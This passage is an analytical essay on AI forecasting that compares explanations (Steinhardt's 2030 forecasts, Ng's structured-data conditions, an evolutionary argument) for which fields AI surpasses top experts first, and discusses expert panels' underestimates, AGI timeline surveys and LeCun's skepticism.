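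OpenAI's model may be taking over some of the work of choosing research questions. Some questions in the 722 manuscripts were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company could have thought of them. They suggested that the model had set these questions itself, and OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. Even if it did, somebody still has to decide which answers matter. Developers could train a model on such decisions, but a journal's verdict takes months and still reflects the reviewers' opinions. Whether other researchers build on a result is better evidence, though it can take years to emerge.

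## Forecasts of which fields would go first

People can fit many explanations to results they already know, so forecasts are a stricter test of the data and breadth conditions. If the conditions are useful, people who reasoned from them should have correctly predicted the fields where AI would first surpass the best human experts.

### Steinhardt's list for 2030

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made unusually specific forecasts in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), three months after GPT-4 came out. He measured how fast systems had been improving, extended the trend to 2030, and adjusted for possible slowdowns and speedups. He thought most people instead look at current systems and add whatever improvement feels reasonable.

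He expected a language model of 2030 to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, and perhaps at protein engineering. For hacking, he reasoned that a model could search large amounts of code more thoroughly than people can. For mathematics, he pointed out that scores on a standard test had risen more than 30 points in one year and that a computer can check the work. He also thought GPT-4 probably already knew about more subjects than any living person, but he didn't single out medicine or any other field for its breadth. His list therefore mainly tests the condition that data can be made without human labour.

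He gave three criteria for the tasks that such a model would affect most:

- the task uses skills at which the model is strong compared with people;
- any outside data it needs is quick and easy to collect, which rules out expensive physical experiments;
- the task splits into parts that the model can do reliably, or it has a clear, automatic measure of success.

Mathematics research met all three. In machine learning research, he expected models to run experiments and write them up while people chose the direction and judged the results.

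He also quoted median forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The table compares his forecasts and theirs with what happened.

| Forecast in June 2023 | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 92% on MATH, a test of competition problems (Metaculus) | 2025 | OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a 500-problem sample in September 2024 |
| Olympiad gold medal (Metaculus) | 2028 | Gold-medal score in July 2025 |
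| 80% on APPS, a set of programming problems (Metaculus) | 2027 | No clear result, as developers moved to harder tests |
| Superhuman programming | 2030 | OpenAI reported a perfect score at the 2025 ICPC finals, ahead of every human team |
| Superhuman hacking | 2030 | By 2026, models had found flaws that experts had missed, but had not faced the best human hackers in a direct contest |
| Better than most mathematicians at proving stated theorems | 2030 | By 2026, models had proved results that mathematicians had left open |
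| Runs machine learning experiments under human direction | 2030 | In two cases in 2026, agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results |
| Assembles a scale-model Ferrari by itself | 40% chance by 2030 | Still open |

Steinhardt picked the right fields, and where progress can be clearly dated, it came sooner than expected. His forecast for mathematicians was quite cautious. He gave a 50% chance that the model would prove more of five random theorems from a combinatorics journal than the median mathematician at one university, and do so faster.

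However, programming and mathematics were already improving quickly in 2023, so someone who extended the trends without considering automatic checkers might have made the same list. Silver and Sutton's prediction relies more directly on the data condition, but they published it in 2025, when many of the results were already known.

### Ng's conditions

In a 2017 online course, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, named four tasks at which machine learning was already much better than people: choosing advertisements, recommending products, predicting delivery times and deciding whether to approve a loan. He noted that all four used structured data, such as a table of a customer's past purchases. None of the tasks involved natural perception, such as seeing or hearing, and developers had more examples than any person could look at.

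Meehl's statistical formulas fit this description well, since they used test scores and criminal records. Go fits too, because a board position is easy to write down exactly and self-play supplies millions of examples. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, as many as 580 professionals would play if each played 1,000 games a year for 50 years.

Perception has been less of an obstacle than Ng's list suggests. A network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye, and the Delft drone used a camera to beat champion pilots. Ng allowed for exceptions, including speech recognition and some medical images. Text is not structured data either, yet language models can diagnose difficult cases from written descriptions better than a generalist working alone.

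Having many examples to train on isn't enough for AI to surpass experts. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because the networks would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. Hospitals had plenty of scans, but radiologists supplied many of the labels, and their job involves more than reading scans. Ng's warning about perception also gave reason to doubt the forecast, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is better.

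Ng also gave a reason why progress should slow once a system passes people. Suppose a team of doctors misreads 0.5% of scans and a model misreads 0.6% of the scans it trained on. The developers know the model can improve by at least 0.1 percentage points. If its error falls to 0.3%, they no longer know how much further it could fall, and the doctors can't reliably correct its mistakes. This argument applies when human judgement is the best available guide to the right answer. It is much weaker for Go or formal proof, where a checker still works after the system has passed every human.

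### Where evolution gave people little help

Steinhardt also suggested that AI would lead in mathematics partly because people aren't very good at it. Evolution shaped human brains for seeing, moving and dealing with one another, but not for algebra. A machine therefore needs less ability to surpass people at algebra than at catching a ball. He expected physical skills to come later because people are better at them and because data about the physical world costs more to collect.

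This argument explains why programs beat chess champions long before robots could reliably tidy a room. But it does little to distinguish one profession from another, since evolution didn't prepare anyone for cardiology, tax law or number theory. Drone racing and table tennis also fit the argument poorly, since both depend on fast vision and movement, yet machines have beaten experts at both.

### Forecasting as a test case

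Predicting the news is a useful test because the explanations lead to different expectations of how well AI will do. Both main conditions favour AI, because events eventually show which predictions were right and the questions cover more subjects than anyone can master. Ng's conditions favour AI less, because much of the evidence is in news articles.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, still had a modest lead over the best language models. They noted that the statistician Nate Silver had predicted this lead would last 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one to two.

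Cowen's answer was much closer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

Developers can test many versions of these systems on a single past event. They give a system only the information available before the event, let it make a prediction and compare the prediction with what happened. They then change its instructions or sources and run it again on the same question. This works because the system, unlike a person, doesn't remember the answer.

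In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to a separate claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters. It points out that the claim compares improving models with human results from a single exercise in 2024. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and programs competed in the same season.

AI systems are weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in November 2026 experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these. Conditional questions are as broad as ordinary ones but much harder to check, because only one party wins and nobody sees what would have happened if the other had won. The data condition predicts this weakness, though the models tested a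 year earlier may also have misunderstood the questions.

The table compares the four explanations across six fields.

| Field | Data made or checked without people | Too broad for one person | Structured data and no perception | Little help from evolution | Has AI beaten top humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone racing | Mostly | No | No | No | Yes, in one contest |
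| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | On some open problems |
| Predicting the news | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, in one tournament |
| Diagnosis from written cases | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Lone generalists, but not a panel |
| Choosing research questions | No | Yes | No | Yes | Not shown |

The data condition fits these results best. Breadth wasn't necessary in Go or drone racing, and it hasn't been enough for choosing research questions. Ng's description and the evolutionary argument both fail to account for drone racing. Ng's description also fails to account for news forecasting, and the evolutionary argument doesn't explain the difficulty with research questions. This test is limited because someone else could reasonably choose other fields or fill in some cells differently, and the outcomes were already public.

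### Where expert panels were too slow

Even people who know which fields will improve first can badly misjudge the dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters did so by more.

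In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025.

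A reader of the institute's post pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so 33% means five. When the panel made its forecasts, the leading models had solved one each. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.14^k\,0.86^{15-k} \approx 5\%.$$

Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the best result among several models tends to be a lucky one. Either way, the score doesn't measure progress very precisely.

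Forecasts about mathematics were too slow by a much larger margin. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If OpenAI's September 2026 Navier–Stokes claim holds up, the survey median was about 28 years too late.

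Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He also failed to appreciate that low scores can grow by doubling. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in one period may reach 32% after three more, while a forecast that adds two points each period would give 10%.

Forecasters underestimated AI progress more on some tests than on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research engineering, and fairly close on tests of software repair and computer use. They were 20 points too low on a hacking test, partly because some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend. Programs can score all of these tests, so knowing that a program can check the work in a field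 isn't enough to predict how fast AI will improve in it.

### Why the date for every field is so much later

The same panel expects it to take decades for AI to beat professionals across all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

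The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply a chance of only about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ by 2050.

These dates are compatible with very fast progress in mathematics. If $T_i$ is the year in which AI passes the required level in occupation $i$, then the first success comes at $\min_i T_i$, but the definition asks for

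$$\max_i T_i.$$

Suppose each of 100 occupations has a 95% chance of meeting the standard by 2035. If those chances were independent, the chance that all 100 would meet it by then would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The true figure would be higher, because one advance can help in many occupations. Still, a few occupations with slow feedback or no checker could delay the date when all of them meet the standard by decades. A system could also prove theorems better than any mathematician and still fail the test for that occupation, because mathematicians also teach, advise students and choose problems.

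The wording of a question can also produce late dates. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2047. When they asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, the median was 2116. A machine that could do every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that an earlier survey had given 2061 instead of 2047, and that it's unclear whether such changes reflect new evidence or a habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

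The panel's recent errors are another reason to doubt the 2050 forecast. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on the same measure before the survey closed. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, so underestimating progress on programming tests doesn't show that they are equally wrong about whole occupations.

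### LeCun's dissent

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. According to the newsletter *AGI Forecasting*, he argues that models trained on text lack the "world model" that even simple animals have, and that making them larger won't provide one. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave, which lets an animal predict what will happen if it jumps. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun still didn't consider language models a viable path to that goal.

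Some of the experiments described earlier support him. Vafa's network predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity, and the Delft drone had no way to avoid other drones. A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive with a few dozen hours of practice and can cope with many situations that their lessons didn't cover.

Proofs of open problems show that a system can surpass experts in mathematics before anyone settles whether it has a world model. LeCun could still be right even if AI surpassed every living mathematician, because he is talking about human-level intelligence in general, and because developers train such systems not only on text but also with programs that check proofs.

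LeCun also told Time that progress "almost always takes longer" than people predict. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026, and four were too optimistic. The one that came true was that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site selects the loudest predictions, so its count exaggerates how often forecasts are too optimistic. But the successful forecast was about a contest with clear marking, while the others were about whole jobs, an industry's output or intelligence in general.

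If LeCun is right, larger language models should keep struggling with unfamiliar physical tasks, even as they prove harder theorems. Steinhardt's forecast about the model Ferrari would be a fairly good test of this, unless someone builds a simulator of that kit first.
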